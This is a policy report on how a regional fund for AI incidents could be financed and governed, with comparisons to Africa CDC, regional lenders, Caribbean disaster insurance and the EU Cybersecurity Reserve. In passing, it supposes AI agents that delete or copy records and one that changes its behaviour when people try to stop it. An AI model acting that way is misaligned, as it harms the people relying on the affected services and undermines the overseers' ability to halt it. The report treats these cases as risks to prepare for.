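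WHO ended its global emergency in September 2025, while Africa CDC kept the continental one in force because of the situation in Africa. Both decisions could be right, since an outbreak may stop threatening the world while it is still serious in one region. That possibility is a better argument for letting a regional body declare emergencies independently than the fact that Africa CDC declared its emergency one day before WHO in 2024.

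Africa CDC is least independent in its funding. African leaders approved an epidemic fund for it in early 2025, while the United States was sharply cutting health aid. The amount African governments had paid into that fund by the end of 2026 is unconfirmed. Anyone using Africa CDC as a model would first need to know that amount and the share of the agency's ordinary budget that comes from outside the continent. If most of the budget still comes from outside, Africa CDC may be able to declare an emergency but not to pay for the response.

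### Two regional lenders

The Latin American Reserve Fund began in 1978 as a fund for the Andean countries. For more than four decades, it has lent repeatedly to members that are short of foreign currency. Costa Rica, for instance, borrowed $1 billion in 2017 without an IMF programme. Its members have subscribed about $4 billion, and most of that is already in the fund's accounts.

This is probably the main reason members use it. An applicant does not have to wonder whether its neighbours will send the money. The fund's loans also do not depend on the IMF, so a government can get modest help without the political backlash of an IMF programme. The fund has never needed a detailed division of work with the IMF because its loans are small enough for the two to act separately. But it is too small to have rescued Brazil, Mexico or Argentina, none of which is a member.

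The countries that use the euro set up the European Stability Mechanism in 2012, during a debt crisis that threatened their common currency. It can lend up to €500 billion, more than a hundred times the Latin American fund's capital. It has about €80 billion of paid-in capital and raises the money it lends by selling bonds.

The mechanism had enough money to lend without the IMF, but its treaty says that members will seek the IMF's participation wherever possible, and that a country asking for European help is expected to approach the IMF too. Germany and other creditors wanted an experienced outsider to check the borrowers' plans. In practice, the IMF's role varied. Both institutions lent to Cyprus in 2013. In Spain, the IMF monitored a European loan for the banks but lent nothing. It also lent no new money for the Greek programme that began in 2015, though it took part in the talks about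 reforms.

A small regional fund may involve a global body because it needs the money. The European case shows that a rich fund may still want the global body's expertise and reputation for strictness. Similarly, a wealthy region could pay for its own response to AI emergencies and invite an outside institute to review the cause.

The mechanism has lent on a large scale before, and its money and staff are still in place, so there is better evidence that it is ready than there is for East Asia's fund. It looks idle by the crude test of recent lending, because it has made no new loans since the Greek programme ended in 2018 and no member used its pandemic credit line.

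### Five conditions compared

The table compares the five bodies on conditions that might explain why they have kept a role. The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Body | Own money | Own expertise and information | Task the global body does late or not at all | Written division of work | Consent of powerful members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Partly: two governments pay | Yes | No: the IAEA also inspects | Yes | Yes |
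| Euratom | Yes, through the EU | Yes | No: the IAEA also inspects | Yes | Yes |
| Africa CDC | Partly: relies on donors | Partly: relies on WHO's vaccine approval | Partly: judges Africa's own risk | Partly: a joint plan for mpox | Yes, but with limited funding |
| Latin American Reserve Fund | Yes, mostly paid in | Partly: knows its members well | Yes: small loans without an IMF programme | No | Yes, though the largest economies are outside |
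| European Stability Mechanism | Yes | Partly: uses other European bodies and the IMF | Partly: loans on a very large scale | Partly: its treaty seeks IMF involvement | Yes |

Expertise and consent are at least partly present in every row. For expertise, this agrees with Gray's finding about staff and with the survival of the river commissions. Consent is less informative, because a body that its powerful members opposed would probably never have started, as Japan found in 1997.

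The other conditions do not hold as general rules. ABACC and Euratom have stayed active even though the global body left no gap for them to fill, perhaps because nuclear neighbours value a second opinion. The Latin American fund has managed without a written division of work. Africa CDC has taken a leading part in an emergency without secure funding, though it may find that hard to repeat. East Asia's crisis fund meets several of the conditions but is still idle. It most clearly lacks paid-in money, though that alone may not explain why it is idle.

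Powerful members may also matter less for survival than for funding. The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. But the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, and many such powers later return, often after reforms. The association may arise because dominant powers leave organisations that were already strong. A fund that got half its money from one member could still fail financially if that member left, even if the fund continued to exist legally.

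These cases cannot prove much. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and five bodies can cover at most five. All five were also chosen because they are active, and a fair test would need a similar number of idle bodies chosen without knowing the result. The statistical studies barely cover these bodies. ABACC has two members, too few for either of the general survival studies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would exclude Africa CDC because the African Union created it and the European Stability Mechanism because it is too recent. The conditions are best used as questions to ask about a new fund, and no score on them predicts that it will last.

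### A checklist for an AI fund

Before they sign an agreement, the members of a regional AI fund should be able to answer five questions:

1. How much could the fund spend tomorrow without asking any government or donor for another payment?
2. Who on its staff, or on a list of people its members have promised to release, can read an agent's logs and contain it?
3. What would a member get from the fund that it could not get as quickly from a global body, a developer or a friendly government?
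4. If a global body is working on the same incident, who collects the evidence, who checks it, and what happens if they disagree?
5. Which members could stop the fund from working by withholding money, staff or access to models, and what have they agreed to in writing?

A weak answer to the third question matters most, because a well-funded team can still go idle if nobody has a reason to call it. For a research fund, an equivalent question is whether anyone would notice if its tests stopped.

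Once the fund is running, its members should check for signs of dormancy every year. Most signs can also have harmless explanations, so the table includes a way to tell these apart from real dormancy.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts | The fund has just created them | How long each has been vacant, and why candidates refused |
| No exercises | Staff were busy with a real incident | When the team last reached a developer and moved a test payment |
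| No drawings | The region had no serious incident | Where governments that did have incidents went for help |
| Late contributions | Members have different budget years | Whether the same members are late every year |
| More junior delegates at meetings | The agenda was technical | Whether anyone present could approve a payment |
| Meetings but no new tests or procedures | A dispute has paused decisions | What the fund produced in earlier years |
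| A new name or purpose | The risks have changed | Whether staff and money changed as well |

Missed drills are a more reliable sign than a lack of withdrawals that an incident fund is going idle, because members can schedule drills but not emergencies. A team that has not held a drill for two years has probably lost some of the contacts and habits it would need in an emergency. For the research programme, unfilled posts and unused test results are better signs.

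If several signs appear together, the members need to know whether the fund lacks demand or capacity. Gray similarly distinguishes weak political demand from weak bureaucracy, because the remedies differ. Hiring more staff will not help if governments prefer to call a developer directly. If the fund cannot hire engineers, a new declaration of support will not solve the problem. If neither problem can be fixed, closing the fund may be better than paying for an emergency service that does not work in practice. The founding agreement should therefore specify who would take over its incident records, test methods and trained responders.

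## How large the fund should be and who pays

An incident fund needs enough money to make its members' promise to help one another credible. A fund is most likely to fail in its worst year, so the average yearly cost of incidents is a poor guide to how much it needs. How bad the worst year is depends largely on whether incidents hit the members one at a time or all at once.

### Estimating the losses

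Consider a fund with n members. In any year, each member has a probability p of suffering one serious incident, and the fund pays L for each incident. The expected total cost is npL. The members can work out how much the cost varies from year to year as follows:

1. Give each member a variable that equals 1 in a year with an incident and 0 in a year without one. Its variance is p(1 − p).
2. Let r be the correlation between any two members' variables. It is 0 if their incidents are independent and 1 if an incident always hits everyone. The covariance of any two members is then rp(1 − p).
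3. Add the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, which gives np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].
4. Multiply by L², because each incident costs L.

The variance of the total cost is therefore L²np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r], and the standard deviation is its square root.

Suppose there are ten members, a 10 per cent chance of an incident and a payment of $20 million. These numbers are invented because nobody has the data to estimate them for AI.

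| Correlation r | Expected total cost | Standard deviation | Expected cost plus two standard deviations | Standard deviation per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20m | $19m | $58m | $1.9m |
| 0.5 | $20m | $44m | $109m | $4.4m |
| 1 | $20m | $60m | $140m | $6.0m |

The expected cost is the same in every row, so a finance ministry that looked only at averages would miss the difference. A state acting alone would need $20 million to be sure of paying for an incident, so ten such states would need $200 million in total. A common fund of $60 million could pay for three incidents a year and, if the states' incidents are independent, would fall short in only about 1.3 per cent of years. Pooling would free the other $140 million for other uses.

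At r = 1, pooling removes no risk. No incident occurs in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth an incident hits all ten members and costs $200 million. Each member's share of the cost varies as much as its own losses would without the fund.

At r = 1, a reserve equal to the expected cost plus two standard deviations is $140 million. This is too little whenever all ten members need help, which happens in 10 per cent of years. A reserve of $20 million would fall short just as often, but by a larger amount. If costs followed a bell-shaped distribution, a reserve of the expected cost plus two standard deviations would fall short in only about 2 per cent of years.

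### How closely AI losses might be correlated

A hurricane or an earthquake usually damages a few countries at a time. AI incidents may affect many at once, because governments, hospitals and banks could come to rely on the same few models. If an update makes a widely used agent delete records, customers in every member state could suffer in the same week. Other incidents, such as a hospital giving its own agent too much access, will stay local. The true correlation between countries' losses is therefore probably between 0 and 1.

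A correlation of 0.5 could arise if, in half of all years, a common cause affected either every member or none, and in the other half the members' incidents were independent. Each member's chance of an incident is 10 per cent in both kinds of year. All ten would then need help together in about one year in twenty, and a reserve of $109 million would fall short each time.

Recruiting more members would not solve this problem. If incidents are independent, the standard deviation per member falls towards zero as members join. At a correlation of r = 0.5, it is $4.4 million with ten members and cannot fall below $4.2 million however many join. Recruiting on other continents does not lower this limit if the new members use the same models.

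Founders could roughly estimate r by asking each member which models, cloud providers and security software its critical services depend on. If eight of the ten health services run on one model, the fund should plan for a year in which it owes $160 million. Members could also reduce r, for instance by paying hospitals to keep a backup system from a different supplier.

### When a region needs outside money

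A region needs outside money if a shared failure would cost more than its members could raise within days. Ten rich European states could probably raise $200 million that quickly, but ten small island states probably could not, especially while each was dealing with its own incident.

The fund can get outside money through insurance or credit. A reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, charges the fund a yearly premium and pays once claims pass an agreed level. A credit line costs little until the fund draws on it, but the members must then repay the money.

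Jamaica's catastrophe bond gives an idea of what insurance might cost. Investors put up $200 million, and they lose some or all of it if a strong enough storm strikes Jamaica within a period of four hurricane seasons. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the expected loss is 2.48 per cent a year and the investors' margin for taking the risk is 6.75 per cent. The cover therefore costs about 2.7 times what it is expected to pay out.

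If the illustrative fund with r = 0.5 held $60 million and bought cover for the next $140 million, the cover would pay out about $7 million in an average year and, at the same ratio, cost about $19 million. The fund would pay another $13 million a year in claims from its own money, so each member would owe about $3.2 million a year. Without cover, each member would owe $2 million a year, but the members would have to find $200 million in the worst year. A credit line would probably be cheaper on average, but it would leave the members in debt just when they were all paying for repairs.

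Cover for AI incidents would probably cost more than this, because insurers have decades of storm records but nothing comparable for AI agents. A failure in a popular model could also hit a reinsurer's other customers, so the reinsurer might limit its cover or refuse to sell any. A neighbouring region's AI fund would be a poor reinsurer for the same reason. A development bank or a reinsurer that mainly covers hurricanes and earthquakes would be a better source of help.

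If nobody will sell enough cover, the fund should limit its total payments each year and tell its members the limit in advance. With a limit of $60 million, ten members that all needed help would get $6 million each. That is much less than $20 million, but a health ministry could at least plan around it.

### The Caribbean insurance pool

CCRIF SPC, an insurance pool for governments and utilities in the Caribbean and Central America, has dealt with similar problems since 2007. It was set up after Hurricane Ivan devastated Grenada, and the UK paid part of the cost, according to the British High Commission (2026). Its policies pay according to a storm's strength and the losses a model predicts. Nobody has to inspect the damage first, so the money arrives within 14 days.

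Each member chooses how much cover to buy and pays a premium for it. CCRIF pays the first part of each year's claims from its own money, which insurers call its retention, and reinsurers pay the next part up to a limit. CCRIF SPC's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives these figures for that policy year:

| Policies | Premiums | Maximum cover | Retention | Reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean storms and earthquakes | $33.7m | $935.2m | $34.0m | $201.0m |
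| Caribbean rainfall | $19.0m | $148.5m | $17.0m | $46.0m |
| Central America | $8.1m | $146.2m | $9.0m | $75.5m |
| Electric and water utilities | $1.3m | $35.0m | $3.0m | $26.5m |
| Fisheries | $0.2m | $2.8m | None listed | None |
| Total | $62.3m | $1,267.7m | $63.0m | $349.0m |

If every policy had paid in full, CCRIF would have owed almost $1.3 billion. Reinsurers would have covered $349 million, leaving CCRIF to find more than $900 million. Its capital was $221.5 million at the end of May 2024, according to CCRIF SPC's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024). CCRIF can take this risk because one season is very unlikely to bring the worst possible storm to every member. It estimates that claims on Caribbean storms and earthquakes would use up the reinsurance in only about one year in 700. An AI fund that promised as much with as little capital would be assuming that r is close to zero.

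In the 2024/25 policy year, Hurricane Beryl and several rainstorms led to 14 payouts worth $122.2 million, about twice the year's premiums. In a presentation to its members, CCRIF SPC reported that reinsurers paid $67 million of the claims and that the pool made a net loss of $22 million. The reinsurers sent more than $40 million within ten days of Beryl, so buying reinsurance did not slow the response.

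Hurricane Melissa led to another big claim when it struck Jamaica in October 2025. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026) lists payouts to Jamaica of $70.8 million for the storm, CCRIF's largest ever on one policy, and $21.1 million for the rain. It lists the pool's reserves as $141.2 million in May 2026. This may not be the same measure as the 2024 capital figure, but two such expensive years could explain a large fall.

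CCRIF's payouts to Jamaica covered only about 1 per cent of the estimated $8.8 billion of damage that Melissa caused there (McLeod 2026, *Jamaica gets US$200 million in hurricane disaster protection from World Bank*). By the British High Commission's count, Jamaica raised $662 million from all the sources it had arranged in advance. CCRIF and an earlier catastrophe bond, which provided $150 million, account for part of this. The remaining $420 million or so must have come from Jamaica's other arrangements, which include budget reserves and credit lines. An AI fund should likewise describe its payments as the first money after an incident, so that no health ministry expects it to cover the full cost of repair.

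Even so, members seem to think the pool is worth paying for. Grenada received about $44 million after Beryl and then renewed its policies for about $1.83 million (Gallin, 2025, *Grenada renews CCRIF SPC parametric insurance policies for 25/26*). That payout equalled about 24 years of premiums at the renewal price. All of CCRIF's existing members renewed in 2024/25, and its total cover had grown to $1.57 billion by June 2026 (Artemis, 2026, *CCRIF grows parametric risk pool 9% to $1.57bn of coverage limits*). Visible payouts probably help keep members in the pool, an advantage East Asia's unused crisis fund lacks.

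### Six ways to pay

An AI fund could raise money in at least six ways, and it would probably need several of them.

| Source | Main advantage | What goes wrong | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid-in capital | The fund can spend it at once | It sits idle in quiet years, which tempts governments to use it for something else | The first payments after an incident |
| Callable pledges | Members keep their money until the fund needs it | Members may pay late or refuse | Large claims from a few members |
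| Insurance premiums | Members with higher risks can pay more | Nobody can price AI risks well yet, and poor states may buy too little cover | Regular income once the fund has claims data |
| Levies on developers | The companies that control the models help to pay | A region may not be able to collect from foreign companies | A supplement, mainly in large markets |
| Donor money | Poor states can afford to join | Donors lose interest or change their priorities | Start-up costs and discounts for poor members |
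| Payment by a host state | The fund can open quickly | One government can cut the budget or gain too much influence | Offices, training and exercises |

Callable pledges are weakest when many members have losses at once, and this concern is behind East Asia's talks on paid-in capital. Pledges can replace some paid-in capital for local incidents, but the fund still needs outside money when a model that many members use fails.

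Premiums based on risk could give members a reason to improve their security. A fair premium is a member's probability of an incident multiplied by the payment it would receive. For $20 million of cover, a member with a 5 per cent risk would pay $1 million a year and one with 15 per cent would pay $3 million. But the member at higher risk may also be poorer. The Centre for Disaster Protection (2025) finds a similar problem in disaster finance, where the countries most at risk have far less money arranged in advance than others.

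Donors have helped Caribbean states pay for disaster cover. In 2020, the EU gave CCRIF €10 million, enough to cut members' premiums by at least 26 per cent, according to Searchlight (2020). Donors also paid the full cost of Jamaica's first catastrophe bond in 2021, and Jamaica paid the premiums for the second. An AI fund could ask donors for similar temporary help. It should base any discount on a member's income, not its risk, so that a poor state still pays less if it makes its hospitals safer.

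Levies are attractive because developers can do more than hospitals to prevent a model from causing harm. The rate need not be high. If companies sell $2 billion of AI services a year in the region, a 1 per cent charge would raise $20 million. Collecting it would be harder. Developers could pass the cost on to customers or withdraw from a small market, and their home governments could retaliate. A charge on sales would also miss models that people can download for free, and it would treat careful and careless developers alike. The EU could probably make a levy work, but it would be riskier for a group of small states. In either case, the law should say that paying the levy does not release a developer from liability for damage.

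Voluntary gifts from technology companies can create conflicts of interest. Google's charitable arm supports an ASEAN Foundation programme that has trained more than 100,000 people in AI, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). Such support is fairly harmless for a training programme, but an incident fund might have to decide whether a donor's model had shut down a hospital, so it should keep company money out of its investigations.

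### Host states in Southeast Asia

ASEAN relies on host states for two bodies that do work similar to an AI incident fund's. The first is a regional computer emergency response team, which helps national cybersecurity teams share warnings and train together. Singapore offered to host and pay for it in August 2023 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore Moves Ahead to Establish the ASEAN Regional CERT to Strengthen Regional*). The other members agreed in February 2024, and the team's building opened that October.

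Singapore is providing $10.1 million over ten years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). The agency's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* reports that national teams have had a common channel for sharing information since May 2025 and later used it in their first in-person drill at the new building. The arrangement has therefore been useful at little cost to the other members.

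But the regional team has a modest job. Its eight official functions include keeping a list of contacts, running exercises and supporting training, but none is to pay for repairs or send responders to a member in trouble. Its budget is about $1 million a year, while average claims on the illustrative fund are $20 million, so a host willing to pay for the team might refuse to cover the claims. Singapore also hosts a regional centre for cybersecurity training, according to its Cyber Security Agency, but that centre too prepares people for incidents without paying for the damage.

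Singapore's funding also has an end date, and the other members have little reason to budget for the team before then. ASEAN has at least limited the host's influence by rotating the role of overall coordinator among its members. Malaysia chaired the first meeting. An AI fund could likewise have one state pay for the office and another lead the work.

The second body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, has a host but no confirmed budget. Its founding declaration of October 2025 makes the network voluntary and requires ministers to find a sustainable way to fund it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In January 2026, the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

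The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) says the network was expected to start work in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the network had a budget or had started work by December 2026. MyDIGITAL's *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK TO ADVANCE AI SAFETY* (2025) says that Malaysia will host a permanent secretariat and that the network expects to work with companies, universities and governments outside the region. Hosting the secretariat does not necessarily commit Malaysia to paying for research or training in the ten other ASEAN countries.

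A host also needs expertise. In early 2025, the think tank ISIS Malaysia warned that Malaysia's new National AI Office had to prove itself at home before it could credibly lead the region. In July 2026, Malaysia replaced that office with a larger agency and announced a national AI safety institute, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The institute could lend specialists to the regional network, but it could also compete with the network for Malaysian staff and money, and the government would probably put its own institute first.

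A region that accepts a host's offer should put the yearly amount and the end date in writing and agree on what the other members will pay afterwards. For example, the host could cover all the office costs for five years, and the other members could then take over another fifth each year. If they won't agree to this at the start, they are unlikely to agree when the host's money is about to run out.

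### Whether a UN fund would compete for the same donors

Regional funds that depend on donors may be seeking money from the same governments as the UN. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund for AI skills and computing power, and described the target as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July, he named capacity as one of four priorities for AI governance (杨, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

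There is no sign that the fund has opened or received any money, although its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. It is also about to lose its main advocate, Guterres. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is stepping down after ten years. His successor may have other priorities. A region should not plan its budget around this money.

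If the UN fund goes ahead, it is most likely to compete with regional funds for donations towards training and computing. An aid ministry that has just given $50 million to a global fund for AI skills may see a regional training programme as duplication. Emergency cash is easier to present as a separate need, and some donors may be able to pay for it from disaster or cybersecurity budgets. A rich region that pays for its own fund would hardly be affected.

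The illustrative fund's average claims of $20 million a year are less than 1 per cent of the UN's target, so a regional fund could succeed with a few donors even if most of the money went to the global one. The regional fund's members could ask the UN fund to train responders in the poorest states and ask their regular donors to subsidise those states' premiums. They should pay for the first emergency reserve themselves, because otherwise a change of government in a donor country could leave a hospital waiting for help.

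## Votes, triggers and payment rules

Even a well-financed fund can fail a member in an emergency if its officials have to argue about who may release the money. The founding agreement therefore needs rules on who may request help, which incidents qualify, who confirms them, who votes, what the fund provides and what the recipient owes afterwards. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which sends private security experts to help after serious cyber incidents, already has written rules for most of these steps.

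### Who may ask

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) lets three kinds of user call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve: the cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams of EU members, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, and similar authorities in some associated countries outside the EU. A hospital cannot apply directly, so its government has to apply for it through a single national contact point.

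The request must describe the affected organisation, the likely impact, the help needed, the steps already taken and any other support available. It need not identify who or what caused the incident.

An AI fund could copy most of this. A government can combine requests from several hospitals, and a known contact point makes false requests less likely. But a government may delay out of embarrassment, or the incident may have cut off its contact point. The fund should therefore have a deputy contact in each country and a telephone line independent of government networks. It could also let hospitals raise an alarm directly, so that the fund's staff can ask the government whether it wants help.

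### What counts as a qualifying incident

The Reserve covers what EU law calls significant and large-scale incidents. Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the auditors' description of a significant incident as one that causes "major disruption, significant financial losses, or substantial harm to people or organisations". The underlying directive also counts incidents capable of causing such harm. A similar clause would let an AI fund pay for early containment.

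The cyber definition does not settle whether an AI system was responsible. The members could ask experts to decide this in each case, or use an automatic trigger that releases money when a measurement passes an agreed level. An automatic trigger is fast and hard for politicians to block, but it creates basis risk, the risk that what the trigger measures differs from the harm people suffer.

Malawi's experience in the drought of 2015–16 is a well-known example. The government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The insurance depended on a computer model that used satellite rainfall data to estimate crop losses and the number of people affected. The process went roughly as follows:

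1. The rains failed, and Malawi declared an emergency in April 2016. Official assessments found that about 6.5 million people would need food aid.
2. The model estimated that the drought had affected only about 21,000 people, too few for any payout.
3. A review found that the model assumed a slow-growing type of maize. Many farmers had switched to a faster type, which the dry spell hit at a different stage of growth.
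4. After correcting this assumption, African Risk Capacity agreed to pay about $8 million. The money arrived in early 2017.

These figures are widely reported but not confirmed against the agency's own records. If they are right, a system designed to pay quickly took around nine months to pay after the emergency declaration.

The main problem was the model's outdated assumption about what farmers in Malawi were growing, rather than the rainfall data, and people with local knowledge had to challenge the result. An AI fund with an automatic trigger should therefore give members a quick way to appeal. It should also test the trigger against past incidents every year, because the uses of AI will probably change faster than the maize grown in Malawi.

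### What an AI trigger could measure

No measurement for AI incidents is as simple as rainfall. The table gives four possibilities, each of which could fail in both directions.

| Measurement | Harm it could miss | Payment it could cause by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that a hospital or payment system is down | An agent quietly copies patient records | A power cut closes the hospital |
| Number of records deleted or altered | A chatbot gives patients dangerous advice | An ordinary software fault deletes files |
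| The developer suspends a model | People download the model freely, so nobody can suspend it | The developer suspends the model as a precaution |
| Several members report the same failure within a day | An agent attacks only one member | A cloud provider has an unrelated fault |

The number of hours a service is down is probably the most useful of these, because officials can check it without the developer's cooperation. It measures the harm directly and doesn't require anyone to establish the cause first. The fund could reduce mistaken payments by also asking for some sign of AI involvement, such as logs showing that an agent had access to the affected system.

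This trigger should release only a small payment. Suppose the fund pays $1 million whenever a major public hospital is down for 12 hours and there is some sign of AI involvement. If three hospitals qualify in a year and one failure turns out to have another cause, the fund has misspent $1 million at most, and it can ask for that back. The same error rate would be much harder to accept with $20 million payments, so experts should judge larger claims.

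Experts can be slow to reach a judgement, and governments can lobby them. The developer may also not have the evidence for days, as in the Hugging Face case.

### Who confirms the incident

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, buys the Reserve's services and assesses requests from EU members and institutions, which it must answer within 48 hours. It first checks that the incident is serious enough and that the applicant has tried to limit the damage. It then decides how much help to give, considering the scale of the incident, the importance of the affected organisation and the risk that the damage will spread to other countries. If two requests rank equally, a request from an EU member takes priority over one from another user.

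An AI fund's staff could follow the same order for the first payment, with a shorter deadline. Forty-eight hours is reasonable for sending a repair team but long for containing an agent that is still active.

For larger claims, the members could agree each year on a list of perhaps fifteen experts. Three of them would judge each claim, excluding anyone from the applicant's government or with a financial interest in the developer. They should only have to find that an AI system more likely than not caused the harm. A higher standard of proof would leave many genuine victims without help, though it might be right for a court case against the developer.

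Even good assessors depend on others for information. According to Eunews, the European Court of Auditors found in September 2026 that the EU still had not formally defined how its two main cyber networks should work together, and that national security laws restricted what members could share. An AI fund could face the same problem if an applicant refused to show its logs to a neighbour's experts. The members should agree in advance what an applicant must disclose, and to whom, to receive a larger payment.

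### Who votes

The members could decide claims by consensus, by a weighted vote or by delegating the decision to an official. Consensus protects every member from having its money spent against its will. But it lets a state that pays 5 per cent of the budget block help for any of the others. If five members each had a 90 per cent chance of approving a sound request, and decided independently, all five would approve it only 59 per cent of the time. With ten members, the figure falls to 35 per cent.

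Weighted votes avoid this, but the details matter. Suppose five members, A to E, have votes in proportion to their contributions, and approving a claim takes at least two-thirds of all votes. The members then consider capping A's 40 votes at 30 and sharing the other 10 equally among B to E.

| Member | Share of contributions (%) | Votes without the cap (%) | Votes with the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
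| A | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 27.5 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 22.5 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Without the cap, the other four members together have 60 per cent of the votes, less than the two-thirds needed to approve a claim, so A can block any claim alone. With the cap, they have 70 per cent and can approve a claim even if A votes against it.

The change is smaller than it looks. All four other members must agree to overrule A, so A can still block a claim by persuading any one of them, even E. The cap also makes some claims harder to approve. A, B and E together had 70 per cent of the votes before the cap, enough to approve a claim, but have only 65 per cent after it, which is too few. The same is true of A, C and D. Of all the possible combinations of members, nine can approve a claim without the cap and only eight can with it.

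The cap can also fail when the applicant does not vote on its own claim. If D applies, 87.5 votes remain, and A's 30 are just over a third of them, so A can again block the claim alone. The same happens if B or C applies, but not if E does. The members can fix this by recalculating the cap for each claim, so that A never has more than 30 per cent of the votes that count.

A might pay less in return for having fewer votes. If the fund needs $60 million, A's 40 per cent share is $24 million. If A pays only 30 per cent, to match its votes, it will pay $18 million and the others will have to find another $6 million. If A leaves, the others will have to increase their original payments of $36 million by two-thirds to keep the fund the same size.

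Some large payers may accept a smaller share of the votes than of the payments. Japan has pledged 32 per cent of the money in East Asia's crisis fund for 28.4 per cent of the votes, although it keeps its money until another member borrows. A state that must pay in advance may want more in return. The members could offer A its full 40 per cent of the votes on the budget and rule changes, and apply the cap only to emergency claims. They could also limit how much A pays in any one year.

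Another option is to leave the votes uncapped and lower the threshold to 60 per cent. The other four could then overrule A with exactly 60 per cent, and A would keep all its votes. But A and B, or A and C, could approve a claim by themselves, which the smaller members might dislike more than the original veto.

How the fund treats members who do not answer may matter as much as the voting weights. Suppose that, under the capped system, A opposes a claim and E's minister cannot be reached. The claim fails because B, C and D have only 62.5 per cent of the votes. It would succeed under a rule that approved claims unless members with more than a third of the votes objected within 24 hours. This rule suits urgent claims, where a missing minister should not decide the outcome.

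Even a fast vote is too slow for the first hours of an incident, so delegated release lets an official act immediately, within limits that the members have already approved. The fund's director could release up to $1 million for each incident and $5 million a year in total, and would have to report each payment to the board within a day. If all of these payments in a year were mistakes, a $60 million fund would lose about 8 per cent of its money.

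The EU usefully combines delegation with voting in its Cybersecurity Reserve. ENISA decides on each request from an EU member, without a vote by national governments. For a country outside the EU, governments vote beforehand, in the Council, on whether it may use the Reserve for up to a year, and the European Commission then assesses each request. The Council's draft decision on Ukraine's access was dated 18 May 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*), and the Council approved it on 15 June (Telecompaper, *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*). Four weeks is acceptable for deciding who is eligible but would be too long during an attack. Members of an AI fund could similarly limit their political arguments to an annual decision on who is eligible.

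### Services instead of cash

Much of what a government needs in the first days of an incident is skilled labour, which it may not be able to hire quickly even if it has the money. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve therefore signs contracts with security companies in advance. The companies must prove their experience, protect confidential information, start quickly and work in the languages required by the countries they serve. They must also pass a check on who owns and controls them, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

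The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is fairly cheap. Under an agreement signed in August 2025, ENISA receives €36 million for it over three years (ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?* and the European Commission give the same figure). That is €12 million a year, or about €440,000 for each of the 27 EU members. The money could pay for some expert teams but not for rebuilding a national health service's computers.

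If governments do not use the experts' time for emergencies, the companies can provide exercises, training or security tests instead. This is a sensible way to keep money from sitting idle in quiet years, and it gives members something to show taxpayers. But an incident could happen just after the fund has used its last expert days on training. An AI fund could keep a minimum number of days for emergencies until its next contract begins. EU law also lets unspent money for the Reserve carry over into the following year, which reduces the pressure to spend it in December.

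It is hard to tell how well the Reserve works in an emergency. DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026) counts 145 support services in 2025, including 75 tests in which experts tried to break into a system, 23 exercises and 16 activated incident response contracts. Most of this work was preparation. DCOD credits the services to the Reserve, but some may belong to an earlier ENISA support programme, since ENISA took over the Reserve only in August 2025.

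In May 2026, Moldova was the only country outside the EU to have benefited from the Reserve, according to Pisonero Hernández, but ENISA would not give details of services or users. "Benefited" could mean that Moldova received help in an emergency, or only that it was eligible. Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine can now request help too, but not whether it has. No public count of emergency deployments had been confirmed by December 2026. The Commission must evaluate the law by 5 February 2027, and its report may include a count.

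An AI fund would probably need to provide both services and cash. A cybersecurity company can isolate a network and restore backups, but it may have little experience of an AI agent that changes its behaviour when someone tries to stop it. The fund should test companies on such cases before signing contracts. It also needs to know how many other clients each company has promised to help, in case those clients all need help at once. The fund would need cash for new servers, temporary staff and payments to people who have lost their benefits or wages.

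### What recipients owe

Each recipient should at least have to explain itself to the other members. Users of the Reserve must report within two months on the service they received, its results and the lessons learned. ENISA can also review the incident itself, but only if the governments concerned agree. An AI fund could require consent to such a review before paying anything above the first $1 million, because members might otherwise pay for the same mistake twice.

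A member should not normally have to repay money it received for a genuine claim. If the investigation finds that an ordinary computer fault caused the incident, the member could repay the first payment over three years without interest. Demanding immediate repayment would make governments afraid to ask for help while the cause was still uncertain. A government that lied should repay everything at once and temporarily lose access to the fund.

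The agreement also needs a rule for compensation from the developer. Suppose an incident costs a member $25 million, the fund pays $20 million, and the developer later pays $15 million. The member would then have received $35 million and should return the extra $10 million to the fund.

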